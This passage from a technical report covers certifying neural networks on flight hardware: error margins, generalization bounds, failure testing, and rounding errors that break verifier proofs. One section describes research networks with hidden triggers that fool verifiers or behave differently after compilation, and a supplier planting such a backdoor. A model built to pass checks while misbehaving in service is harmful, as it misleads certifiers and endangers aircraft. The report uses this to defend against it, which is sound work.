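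Aït-Aïssa and colleagues tried to speed up execution by spreading the layers over four cores. They didn't change the code for each layer, so the sums inside a layer kept their order. For an image network modelled on GoogLeNet, the bound on execution time fell by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. Two large convolutions near the start account for 83% of the original bound, and the method doesn't divide them between cores. In the part of the network that has parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%.

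At a billion cycles per second, 26.8 billion cycles would take almost 27 seconds per image. This overstates the problem, because the analysis tool didn't support the team's chip, so they calculated the bound for a different ARM processor. The part with parallel branches took 186 million cycles on their own chip, while its bound on the other processor was 2.6 billion. Still, the team recommends ordinary cores for small and medium-sized networks, and the traffic detector is far larger.

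### Working out an error margin

A developer can calculate how far the requirements allow the target model to differ from the trained one, instead of eliminating the difference. Suppose a requirement limits an error measure M to at most R. Valot and colleagues divide that limit in two. The trained model's M must stay below R − g, where g is the increase allowed for the implementation. The target model's outputs must stay within a margin ε of the trained model's, with ε small enough that the implementation increases M by no more than g.

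For the largest error, the relation between g and ε takes one line:

|f2(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f2(x) − f1(x)| + |f1(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + |f1(x) − f(x)|

The error can grow by at most ε, so g = ε. The same holds for the mean absolute error (MAE), which ignores the signs of the errors, and for the bias, which is the average signed error. A model with an MAE of 0.053 and a limit of 0.07 has a margin of 0.017.

Each requirement limits how far the target model may differ from the trained one, and the target model must stay within the smallest of these margins. If the trained model only just meets a requirement, that margin is zero, and the target model would have to reproduce the trained model exactly. Training a better model widens the margins and so makes the implementation easier.

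For classifiers, Valot and colleagues replace the formula with a search. The developer chooses a value of ε, shifts the scores for each test image by up to that amount in the least favourable way, and counts how many answers are still correct. The developer repeats this for several values and reads the largest acceptable ε from the resulting table.

For detectors, a corner of each predicted box is moved by ε in the direction that most reduces the box's overlap with the true box. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 pixels, and the trained model's box starts at the same corner but measures 9 by 9. Their overlap is 0.81. If the opposite corner can move inward by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, the overlap can fall to 8.5 × 8.5 / 100, or about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.75, a detection that had counted as correct would then count as a miss.

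This calculation covers only boxes that move. The traffic detector would need a separate check for boxes that appear or vanish because a confidence score crosses a threshold or non-maximum suppression keeps a different box.

With this method, the team building the flight software doesn't need to know the correct answers. It only compares two sets of outputs, so it can use unlabelled inputs, such as hours of recorded flight data.

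### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 inputs at each of 16 time steps. It has three recurrent (LSTM) layers, which pass results from one time step to another, and one ordinary layer. The other estimates mechanical loads and has three ordinary layers. The team trained both in Keras with 32-bit numbers and exported them to ONNX.

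The engineers had to change the exported files before any code generator would accept them. No generator they considered supported the LSTM operator, so they rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software that generates C code. For the load estimator, they used the generators ACETONE and onnx2c. The flight-type computer was an NXP T1042, an embedded PowerPC processor. The engineers switched off compiler optimizations.

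The strictest requirement for both models was a minimum R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the correct answers. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The weight estimator scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, and the load estimator scored 0.821 against a minimum of 0.80. The team converted these results into error margins of 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the load estimator.

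The table shows the team's verdicts and the largest difference from the trained model over 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load estimator. The models ran on an Intel server, except in the T1042 row.

| Number format | Weight estimator, margin 0.008 | Load estimator, margin 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006, pass | Not reported |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
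| 32-bit floating point on the T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| Half precision | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16 | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

With 32-bit numbers, moving to a different processor, compiler and code generator used up less than a ten-thousandth of either margin. The 64-bit version of the weight estimator differed from the trained model by almost as much as the 32-bit versions did, although its own rounding errors are far smaller, so most of the difference probably comes from rounding in the trained model.

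The evidence for the reduced formats is more limited, because none of them ran on the T1042. Two of the verdicts also look odd, because the load estimator fails with bfloat16 and with 14-bit integers even though the printed difference of 0.01 is below the margin of 0.015.

### A flaw in the squared-error budget

The margins for R² depend on how much the mean squared error (MSE) can grow, and here the published formula is too optimistic. Let δ be the trained model's error on a sample, f1(x) − f(x), and let e be the difference that the implementation adds, f2(x) − f1(x). Squaring their sum and averaging over all samples gives

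new MSE = old MSE + average of e² + 2 · average of e·δ

The second term is at most ε². Valot and colleagues bound the third by 2ε·|Bias|, which gives a total budget of ε² + 2ε·|Bias|. Their bound holds if the implementation shifts every output by the same amount, but not in general.

Take two samples on which the trained model's errors are +1 and −1. The bias is zero and the MSE is 1. If the implementation adds +0.1 to the first output and −0.1 to the second, the errors become +1.1 and −1.1, and the MSE rises to 1.21. The formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. In the worst case, every difference has the same sign as the error it adds to, and the budget has to be

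g = ε² + 2ε·MAE

The paper's appendix states no assumption that rules this case out. For a related measure, it assumes that the differences average zero, but that is also true in this example. The original formula would hold if the differences were uncorrelated with the trained model's errors. That is plausible for rounding but less certain for quantization, which cuts off extreme values, where a model's errors may also lie mostly in one direction. A developer who relies on this assumption would have to check it.

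The paper gives no corrected margin, but its rounded figures are enough to estimate one. The weight estimator has an MSE of 0.005 and an R² of 0.841, so the variance of the correct answers is about 0.005/0.159, or 0.031. R² can fall by 0.011, which lets the MSE rise by about 0.00035. With the bias of 0.017, the published formula gives

ε² + 2ε · 0.017 = 0.00035, so ε ≈ 0.008

This reproduces the paper's margin. Replacing the bias with the MAE of 0.053 gives

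ε² + 2ε · 0.053 = 0.00035, so ε ≈ 0.003

Half precision, with a largest difference of 0.003, is then borderline for the weight estimator instead of a clear pass. The 14-bit and 16-bit integers still pass, and the 32-bit code on the T1042 is still within the limit by a factor of more than 4,000.

The load estimator's margin also shrinks to about 0.003, because its bias is close to zero but its MAE is 0.033. Half precision and 16-bit integers still fit within this margin, but bfloat16 and 14-bit integers clearly fail, so the two odd verdicts in the table are right.

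The half-precision weight estimator may still be accurate if the result is borderline, because the worst case requires every difference to be as large as the largest one and to move the output away from the correct value. The developer can calculate R² directly from the half-precision outputs, but this requires labelled data and the result applies only to those samples.

### From the largest observed difference to a limit

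The table lists the largest differences the team observed, but another input could produce a larger one. None of the 4,288 samples produced a difference above the margin. If they were independent and typical of service, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one input in 1,400 would produce one. Samples from the same flight resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than that. Lowering the limit to one input in a million, with the same confidence, would take about three million independent samples with no difference above the margin.

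Valot and colleagues suggest stating such a probability next to the margin in the model description, and choosing inputs specifically for this test. They doubt that the ordinary test set, which EASA's objective IMP-08 specifies, is enough. Engineers assemble that set to measure how well the model predicts, so it may not include the inputs that cause the most rounding or overflow.

The team leaves a proof of the limit to future research. The prospects are good for 32-bit code, because a worst-case rounding bound could be a thousand times too pessimistic and still fit within the corrected margins. The load estimator is easier to bound than the weight estimator, where errors can feed back through 16 time steps in each recurrent layer and make the bound grow faster. In half precision, the observed difference already takes up most or all of the margin, leaving almost no room for a pessimistic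 bound.

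## Can performance be established directly on the flight hardware?

When a reduced number format uses up most of the error margin, a developer can measure the target model's errors directly instead of comparing it with the trained model. A test on the flight computer captures the combined effect of every conversion, kernel and rounding step, but only for the images tested. The developer therefore also needs a generalization guarantee, which is a limit, with a stated confidence, on the error rate for new images of the expected kind.

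### The case for measuring again

Cima and colleagues argue that the target model can have a guarantee of its own, which doesn't depend on the trained model's. Their argument has four steps:

1. A generalization guarantee takes a model's error rate on a known dataset and adds an allowance for new data, the generalization gap.
2. The allowance depends on the data and on the class of models that training could have produced, such as one design with all its possible weights. It doesn't depend on how training picked one model from that class.
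3. Conversion, pruning and quantization produce another model, which belongs to a class of its own.
4. The developer can therefore run the dataset through the target model on the flight computer, count the errors and add the allowance for the new class.

Faults in the learning environment then matter much less. If a GPU miscalculated some training updates, the weights may be worse, but the errors counted on the flight computer will include any that result. The developer still compares the two models' error rates, mainly to catch mistakes. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) likewise evaluates a landing controller by its probability of landing safely, regardless of how it was trained.

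Daedalean and the FAA describe a plan to use this approach in their joint report on a camera-based landing system, which they flew in Florida in March 2021. After installing the networks on the flight hardware, engineers would run them again on the training, validation and test sets, which would reduce the need to prove that the training cluster worked correctly. The project didn't demonstrate the whole argument, because the team collected no separate test set and flew a development computer instead of production hardware.

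### Conditions for the argument

Generalization guarantees describe mathematical functions, so Cima and colleagues assume that the flight computer executes the function correctly, apart from rounding errors that the developer can add to the bound. A bound for networks in exact arithmetic needs this separate allowance for rounding, whereas a bound from a test only requires the computer to process an image in flight as it did in the test. If the batch size or the choice of kernels can change between the two, the program tested may differ from the one that runs in flight.

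The data must also represent operating conditions, which testing on the flight hardware does not ensure. In the Florida project, the network's errors varied more on runways missing from the training data and tended to be biased in one direction. The team concluded that the network had memorised some features of the familiar runways, which a test on those runways alone would not have revealed.

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) deliberately train on every runway where they expect the aircraft to operate, including those at 65 airports that their company's cargo airline serves. Test images from these airports then represent operations, at least until the airline adds a destination. Checking more generally that data represent operations is difficult. Slides from a research project for EASA (2023) report that almost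 no dedicated tools exist for assessing whether data are complete and representative.

Finally, the class has to include the model that runs on the aircraft. Setting some weights to zero leaves a network in its original class, because zero is a possible weight. But an 8-bit network that also rounds its intermediate results generally computes a function that no network in the exact-arithmetic class computes, so it needs its own bound. Cima and colleagues warn that this bound may not be readily available. However, converted models are usually simpler, so the bound may require less data.

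### Three bounds on the gap

The classic bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which some model in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For n independent samples, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For networks that set negative values to zero, Cima and colleagues cite a proof that d grows no faster than W · L · log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. If the unknown constant in this formula is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, a network with 1,000 weights and three layers has a d of about 30,000. With a million samples and 99% confidence, the gap is 0.35, so the network could make no errors on the dataset and still be wrong on 35% of new images.

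If d exceeds n, the bound places no useful limit on the error rate. The class may then be flexible enough to fit any labels on the dataset, even random ones, so a low error rate there isn't evidence that the network will perform well on new data. The traffic detector has 100 million weights, and if it has 50 layers, the same formula gives a d of about 130 billion. A camera that supplies 300 tiles per second would take about 14 years to record that many.

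A counting bound uses the fact that a digital network has a finite number of possible weights. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε with a probability of at most exp(−2nε²). Adding up this probability for all N models in the class gives

gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A network with 1,000 8-bit weights has 2^8000 possible settings. With a million samples and 99% confidence, the gap between measured and true performance is at most about 0.05. This bound holds for all settings at once, so the developer can even measure performance on the training images. The developer also doesn't have to analyze rounding, because each setting defines one function on a given machine, provided that the machine always gives the same output for the same input.

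Simplifying the network tightens this bound. The gap would be about 0.11 with 32-bit weights, compared with 0.053 with 8-bit weights. Removing half of the 8-bit weights would reduce it to about 0.042, even after allowing for the 2^1000 possible choices of which weights to remove. If the developer chose the quantization scales from the same data, the bits needed to encode those scales count too.

For a fresh test set, N is 1, because the developer fixed the model before looking at the data:

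gap ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the gap is about 0.015, whatever the size of the network.

| Bound | Samples | Gap for 1,000 weights | Gap for 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC | 1,000,000 | 0.35 | No useful limit |
| Counting, 8-bit weights | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | No useful limit |
| Fresh test set | 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

For a large vision network, only the test set gives a useful measure of performance. This fits current practice, where assuring a network often amounts to evaluating it on data the developer held back from training, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026).

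### Choosing a version by its test score

The test-set bound weakens if the developer tries several quantized versions of a network on the test set and keeps the best, because the best score is partly luck. The same is true when choosing among networks from different training runs. If 20 versions all had a true error rate of 5% and their errors were independent, the lowest measured error rate on 10,000 images would typically be about 4.6%. Quantized versions of one network tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually smaller.

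The bound for each version has a 1% chance of being wrong, so with 20 versions the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(20/δ), which widens the gap from 0.015 to about 0.020. The 20 must include the versions the developer discarded. If the developer uses one test result to design the next version, the correction must cover every version that could have resulted. It is simpler to choose a version using the validation set and then run the test set once.

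A similar problem arises when a developer keeps adding images until the result looks good enough. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that Hoeffding's bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a bound that holds at every stopping point.

### Counting disagreements instead of errors

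A developer who already has a guarantee for the trained model may be able to extend it without labelling more images. Whenever the target model is wrong, either the trained model is wrong too or the two disagree. If they disagree on at most a fraction η of operational inputs, then

target model's error rate ≤ trained model's error rate + η

To estimate the disagreement rate η, the developer runs both models on unlabelled recordings. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − η)^n, which falls below 5% once η exceeds about 3/n. If the models agree on all n samples, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that η is below about 3/n.

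Suppose the trained model's error rate is at most 4% with 99% confidence, and the trained and target models agree on all of a million independent images. The target model's error rate is then at most 4.0003%, with at least 94% confidence. For 32-bit code that rarely changes a decision, the rule barely raises the limit. But if an 8-bit version changes 2% of the decisions, the rule raises the limit to about 6%, even though some of the changes may correct errors. Measuring the 8-bit model's errors directly would probably give a tighter limit.

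### Failures too rare to count

The 3/n rule also applies to failures. Durand and colleagues assign their runway detector to level C, with a required failure probability of at most one in 10,000 per approach. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Their airline operates more than 400 flights a week, so collecting these at one approach per flight would take up to a year and a half, and a significant change to the model would restart the count.

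The limit given for functions whose failure would be catastrophic is one in a billion. Testing whether a system meets that limit would require about three billion approaches without a failure, or more than 140,000 years of flights at the same rate. Showing that two models disagree on fewer than one input in a billion also takes about three billion independent samples.

No developer can reach such numbers by testing one network, so protection against the rarest failures has to come largely from the rest of the system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study of a hypothetical level A function, that analysing a network in isolation is insufficient.

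### Slow computers and similar frames

Large test sets can take a long time on a flight computer. In the Florida flights, the onboard computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 images take about four hours, a million take 16 days, and three billion take 133 years.

Several identical flight computers can share the work. A developer can also run most of the images on a faster machine that should give the same outputs, which is realistic for a network that uses only integers with fixed rounding and overflow rules. To check the faster machine, the developer can run 300,000 independent images on the flight computer as well, which takes about five days. If every output matches, the disagreement rule gives 95% confidence that the two machines differ on fewer than one image in 100,000.

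A larger problem is that successive video frames are nearly identical. Durand and colleagues' test set contains 3,488 real images from only nine flights. The team didn't split images from the same landing between the training and test sets, so the network isn't tested on scenes it has already seen. But the test images still aren't independent of each other. If haze makes the network miss the runway in one frame, the network will probably miss it in the next.

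With m images per flight and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same flight, n images are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Here m is about 388. If ρ were only 0.1, the 3,488 images would be worth about 88, and the gap at 99% confidence would grow from 0.026 to about 0.16. Counting whole flights avoids having to estimate ρ but leaves very little data: nine flights without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 28% of flights have one. More flights in varied conditions would therefore improve the evidence far more than additional frames from the same nine.

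### Looking for failures on purpose

Durand and colleagues try to reduce the number of tests with a "statistical verifier". It treats the converted model as a black box, so it doesn't matter whether conversion quantized the weights. The verifier chooses flight conditions, and a simulator draws the runway as the camera would see it. The model then either detects the runway or misses it.

The verifier uses an algorithm that Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). The algorithm fits a surrogate, a statistical approximation that takes little compute to run and predicts where the detector will fail. In each round, it tests three new conditions: one where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, one on the predicted border between success and failure, and one where the surrogate predicts a failure.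 At the end, the surrogate predicts the outcome for a grid of 500 by 500 conditions, and the algorithm weights each prediction by how often that condition is expected to occur in service.

The weights correct for the deliberate search for failures. If half of the tests covered conditions that make up 1% of real approaches, each failure in those conditions would count as one fiftieth of a failure. The general technique is called importance sampling.

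Moss and colleagues varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. The detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, but the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. Random sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 images. On three artificial problems with known failure probabilities, the algorithm's estimates were within 1% of the true values after 999 tests.

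Durand and colleagues also report 0.0058, which is 58 times their limit. They stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds, to show what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. Moss and colleagues obtained their figure after 333 rounds and assumed a different spread of approach angles and distances. These differences would normally change the estimate, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a measurement of a finished product. It also applies to single images, while the requirement applies to a whole approach.

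The method is efficient because it assumes that similar conditions give similar results. It could therefore overlook isolated failures, such as an image on which a rounding difference pushes the confidence below the threshold. The result is a single estimate with no guaranteed upper bound, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that it depends largely on the assumed operating conditions. A developer can use the method to find weaknesses and plan flight tests, but it doesn't replace a bound from real data.

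*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses some of these limits by extending importance sampling to systems that make a sequence of decisions, where a failure can develop over many steps. On four such systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from random sampling and earlier methods.

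Ray and Thakkar provide a guaranteed interval instead of a single estimate, but for conventional programs rather than networks. Their tool divides the inputs into regions, proves what the program does in as many regions as it can, and samples only the rest. In one example, a proof covers 99.43% of expected inputs, which makes each sample from the remainder 176 times as informative as one from the whole range. Where failures were rare and concentrated, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. A developer would need proofs that cover large regions of possible images to use this method for a camera network.

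## Does a formal proof about a network still hold on real hardware?

Neural network verifiers are programs that can prove a network follows a rule for every input in a region, including untested ones. But most of them assume exact arithmetic. A flight computer rounds at nearly every step, so a network running on it may break a rule it was proved to follow.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. If some input in the region doesn't, the verifier may find one, called a counterexample.

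The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers scored each possible manoeuvre in each situation, producing a two-gigabyte table. Researchers compressed this table into 45 small networks that need 2.4 megabytes (Jia and Rinard, 2021, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*). Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

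Katz and colleagues listed safety properties for these networks. One concerns an intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, 8 to 23 degrees off the aircraft's nose, and heading in almost exactly the opposite direction. The network must then advise "strong left", even if its previous advisory was "weak right".

A simple verifier calculates the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and y must stay below 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the ranges only show that y is at most 2. If the verifier splits the input range at x = 0, one of the terms is zero in each half, so y is at most 1. This proves that y stays below 1.5.

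Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, and the smaller of two networks that Jia and Rinard trained has 250 such units. Good verifiers avoid most of the splits by calculating tighter ranges. A complete verifier finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may find neither.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams entered and that ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks. The best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025).

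### A theorem that rounding breaks

Manino and colleagues give an example of a true theorem that fails on a computer. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The computer rounds the denominator up from 16.0000029 to 16.0000038, which outweighs the increase in the numerator.

Verifiers also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, sometimes returned false counterexamples for this reason. A developer can detect a false counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof is more dangerous because it provides no input to test.

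Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they always contain the output that the deployed network computes. They prove that interval analysis, which calculates ranges of possible values, and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

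### Proofs that failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They used MIPVerify to prove that no small change to an image's pixels would change its label. They dimmed ordinary images until MIPVerify could only just prove this, then searched for a slightly altered image that the network labelled differently.

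They tried 32 images from each set on five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they refuted.

| Implementation | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix method | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix method | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

Of 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. Winograd's method, which has larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable. The networks were ordinary, but the search deliberately produced unusual images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. The incomplete verifier CROWN did not certify any of the dimmed digits. Jia and Rinard obtained a false proof from CROWN only by building a network for that purpose.

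*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) also uses specially built networks. According to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), these networks contain a hidden trigger, and a complete verifier certifies them as robust even though certain inputs activate the trigger. Szász and colleagues built networks in which the environment is the trigger. One network scored either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the library, the batch size and whether it ran on a CPU or a GPU. None of the verifiers the team tested was practically sound.

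Murray tested ordinary and altered networks against a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. For ordinary 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only when the permitted change to the image was between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, measured as a distance between the original and changed pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, he searched around every certified test image and found no false certificates. After he altered the weights, the same search refuted 24 certificates for the digit network, 204 for a clothing network and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network. The alteration reduced the digit network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%.

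An honest developer who uses 32-bit arithmetic is therefore unlikely to encounter a false proof on ordinary images. But a proof should also cover unusual inputs, and an ACAS Xu property covers a whole region, including any near-ties between two advisories. The developer needs to know how much rounding error the proof can tolerate. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a safety allowance, for example by proving a property for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. The allowance has to come from an error bound that covers both the verifier and the flight software.

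Ladner and colleagues faced the same problem when judging the 2026 competition. They ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned its team full points but couldn't overturn another team's proof. They acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation. An aircraft developer can at least replay counterexamples on the flight computer.

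### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's own method adds a rounding allowance to a simple robustness check. For each competing category, the check requires

m > L · r + E

Here m is the computed gap between the winning score and the competing one, and r is the largest permitted change to the input. L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the gap can change as the input changes. E bounds the rounding errors for the original input and for every other input in the region. If m is 2, L is 5 and r is 0.3, changing the input can reduce the gap by at most 1.5, so the check succeeds if E is below 0.5.

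E holds for any order of addition, like the layer-by-layer bound in an earlier section. Murray tested fully connected networks, mostly with eight to twelve hidden layers. The table shows the share of test images that the method certified for three of these networks. For the last column, he also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

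| Images | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The method certifies nothing in half precision because the worst-case bound is too large. It also doesn't yet cover fused operators, hardware-specific kernels or reduced-precision accelerators, and a flight computer that runs a neural network on camera images may well use all three.

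### Checking every possible input

Jia and Rinard avoid rounding analysis for ACAS Xu by replacing each sensor reading with the nearest value in the original table before it reaches the network. With 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, the network can receive only 860,672 different inputs. A workstation ran the larger of two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds, while ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds to check one property.

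A developer can run the same list on the flight computer. If its outputs are repeatable, the result is a proof about the target model itself, with no assumptions about kernels or rounding. The drawback is coarser input. The angles in the table are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a direction by up to 4.5 degrees, although Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which the advice remained effective. (The next section describes an ACAS Xu design that combines networks with conventional software.)

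This method doesn't work for cameras. Even ten grey pixels with 256 levels each have about 10^24 possible combinations.

### An 8-bit network needs its own proof

Quantization can break a property that holds by a margin much larger than 32-bit rounding error. Suppose a unit computes y = 0.292 · x1 − 0.289 · x2, with x1 and x2 equal and between 0.1 and 1, and the property is that y is positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, it always holds. With 8-bit weights in steps of 2/255, both weights round to 37 steps, so y is 0 and the property fails. With 5-bit weights in steps of 2/31, the weights round to 5 and 4 steps, so y is positive again. A proof for one number format therefore doesn't guarantee the property in another, whether the new format has more bits or fewer.

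Giacobbe and colleagues studied this problem early, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020). *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) then explained that verification methods for standard networks are unsound for quantized ones. It also showed that the quantized problem is harder if the property being verified can refer to individual bits. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities.

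*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that quantization alone doesn't move verification into a harder complexity class when the limits on inputs and outputs are linear. The problem remains in NP, as it is in exact arithmetic, though solving it can still take exponential time. But the paper notes that current tools assume real numbers.

A proof about an integer network holds on every machine that follows the same rounding and overflow rules. Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get a similar benefit on floating-point hardware. If all weights and intermediate results are multiples of 1/128, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/16,384. As long as the machine's error in the sum is less than half of that, rounding to the nearest such multiple removes the error.

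### Verifying the program

A developer can also verify the C code generated for the flight computer. This code specifies the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

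On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on 3% and no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. On the largest group of realistic control networks, the average success rate was 3%. Manino and colleagues, who help to develop ESBMC, conclude that the tools aren't ready for whole networks. Their 2026 update shows no steady improvement. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs and made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114.

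Implementation details also matter for ordinary networks. Earlier counterexamples had refuted 208 properties, but for 2 of these properties, none of the counterexamples still worked after translation into C.

### Proving that two versions agree

An equivalence proof can extend an existing proof to a new version of the network. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines the guaranteed quantization error, an upper limit on the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantized version over a region of inputs. A property proven for the original network's outputs in that region then holds for the quantized network, with an allowance for this limit. Valot and colleagues measured the largest difference on a few thousand helicopter samples, whereas this limit covers every input in the region.

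Research on such limits continues, for instance in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026). However, Murray points out that methods for comparing a network with its pruned or quantized version assume exact arithmetic for both, so the developer still has to add a rounding bound. Proving that two programs agree is harder still. Manino and colleagues cite a study in which software verifiers couldn't prove that different matrix multiplication programs were equivalent for inputs larger than 10 by 10 by 10.

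### Networks from a supplier

The specially built networks matter most to a company that buys a network or has another firm train it. A supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, could make a network that behaves well in the buyer's tests but differently after compilation or quantization, so tests and proofs done before conversion are not enough. *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, from the German research institute BIFOLD, also warns that slight differences between mathematical libraries can undermine the security of AI systems.

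The buyer has to test the converted network on the flight computer, with the same libraries, batch size and number of cores as in service. Any later change to these settings requires new tests, even if the weights stay the same. A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the supplier released it, but not that the original was trustworthy. Under EASA's objectives, the buyer of a ready-made network still has to verify the target model.

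An accuracy test on the flight computer would catch a network whose accuracy drops from 98% to 0.1%, but it could easily miss one like Murray's altered digit network, which lost only 0.07 percentage points. A rounding bound is better for detecting such networks. Murray's method certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances, because their possible rounding errors were far too large. A buyer who finds that a supplier's network has a much larger rounding bound than similar networks should ask why before accepting it.

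The buyer can also compare the converted network, one operator at a time, with a simple, trusted implementation of the model description. When the results differ by more than rounding can explain, *TAO*, the method for checking remote computers, traces the difference to a single operator. This kind of comparison can reveal a tampered compiler or converter on the inputs tested, but not a flaw that was already in the weights. To check for that, the buyer needs access to the training data and code, or has to do the training itself.

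## What can the rest of the system guarantee?

A buyer who can't rule out hidden flaws in a network, or failures too rare to find by testing, can still limit their effect on the aircraft. Safety targets apply to the aircraft and its systems, so the network doesn't have to meet them alone if other equipment can detect its errors, smooth them out or take over.

### Announced and unannounced failures

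A failure is usually less serious if the crew knows about it. In Cima and colleagues' hazard assessment of the traffic detector, when the detector serves as a pilot aid, losing it is a minor failure if the system warns the crew, who then look for traffic themselves. Without a warning, the failure is major, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat. If the aircraft flies itself, losing the detector without warning when a threat is nearby is catastrophic.

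Suppose the network fails in one encounter in 10,000, and a monitor overlooks one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, an unannounced failure occurs in one encounter in ten million. But if 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, the probability is

0.0001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000011

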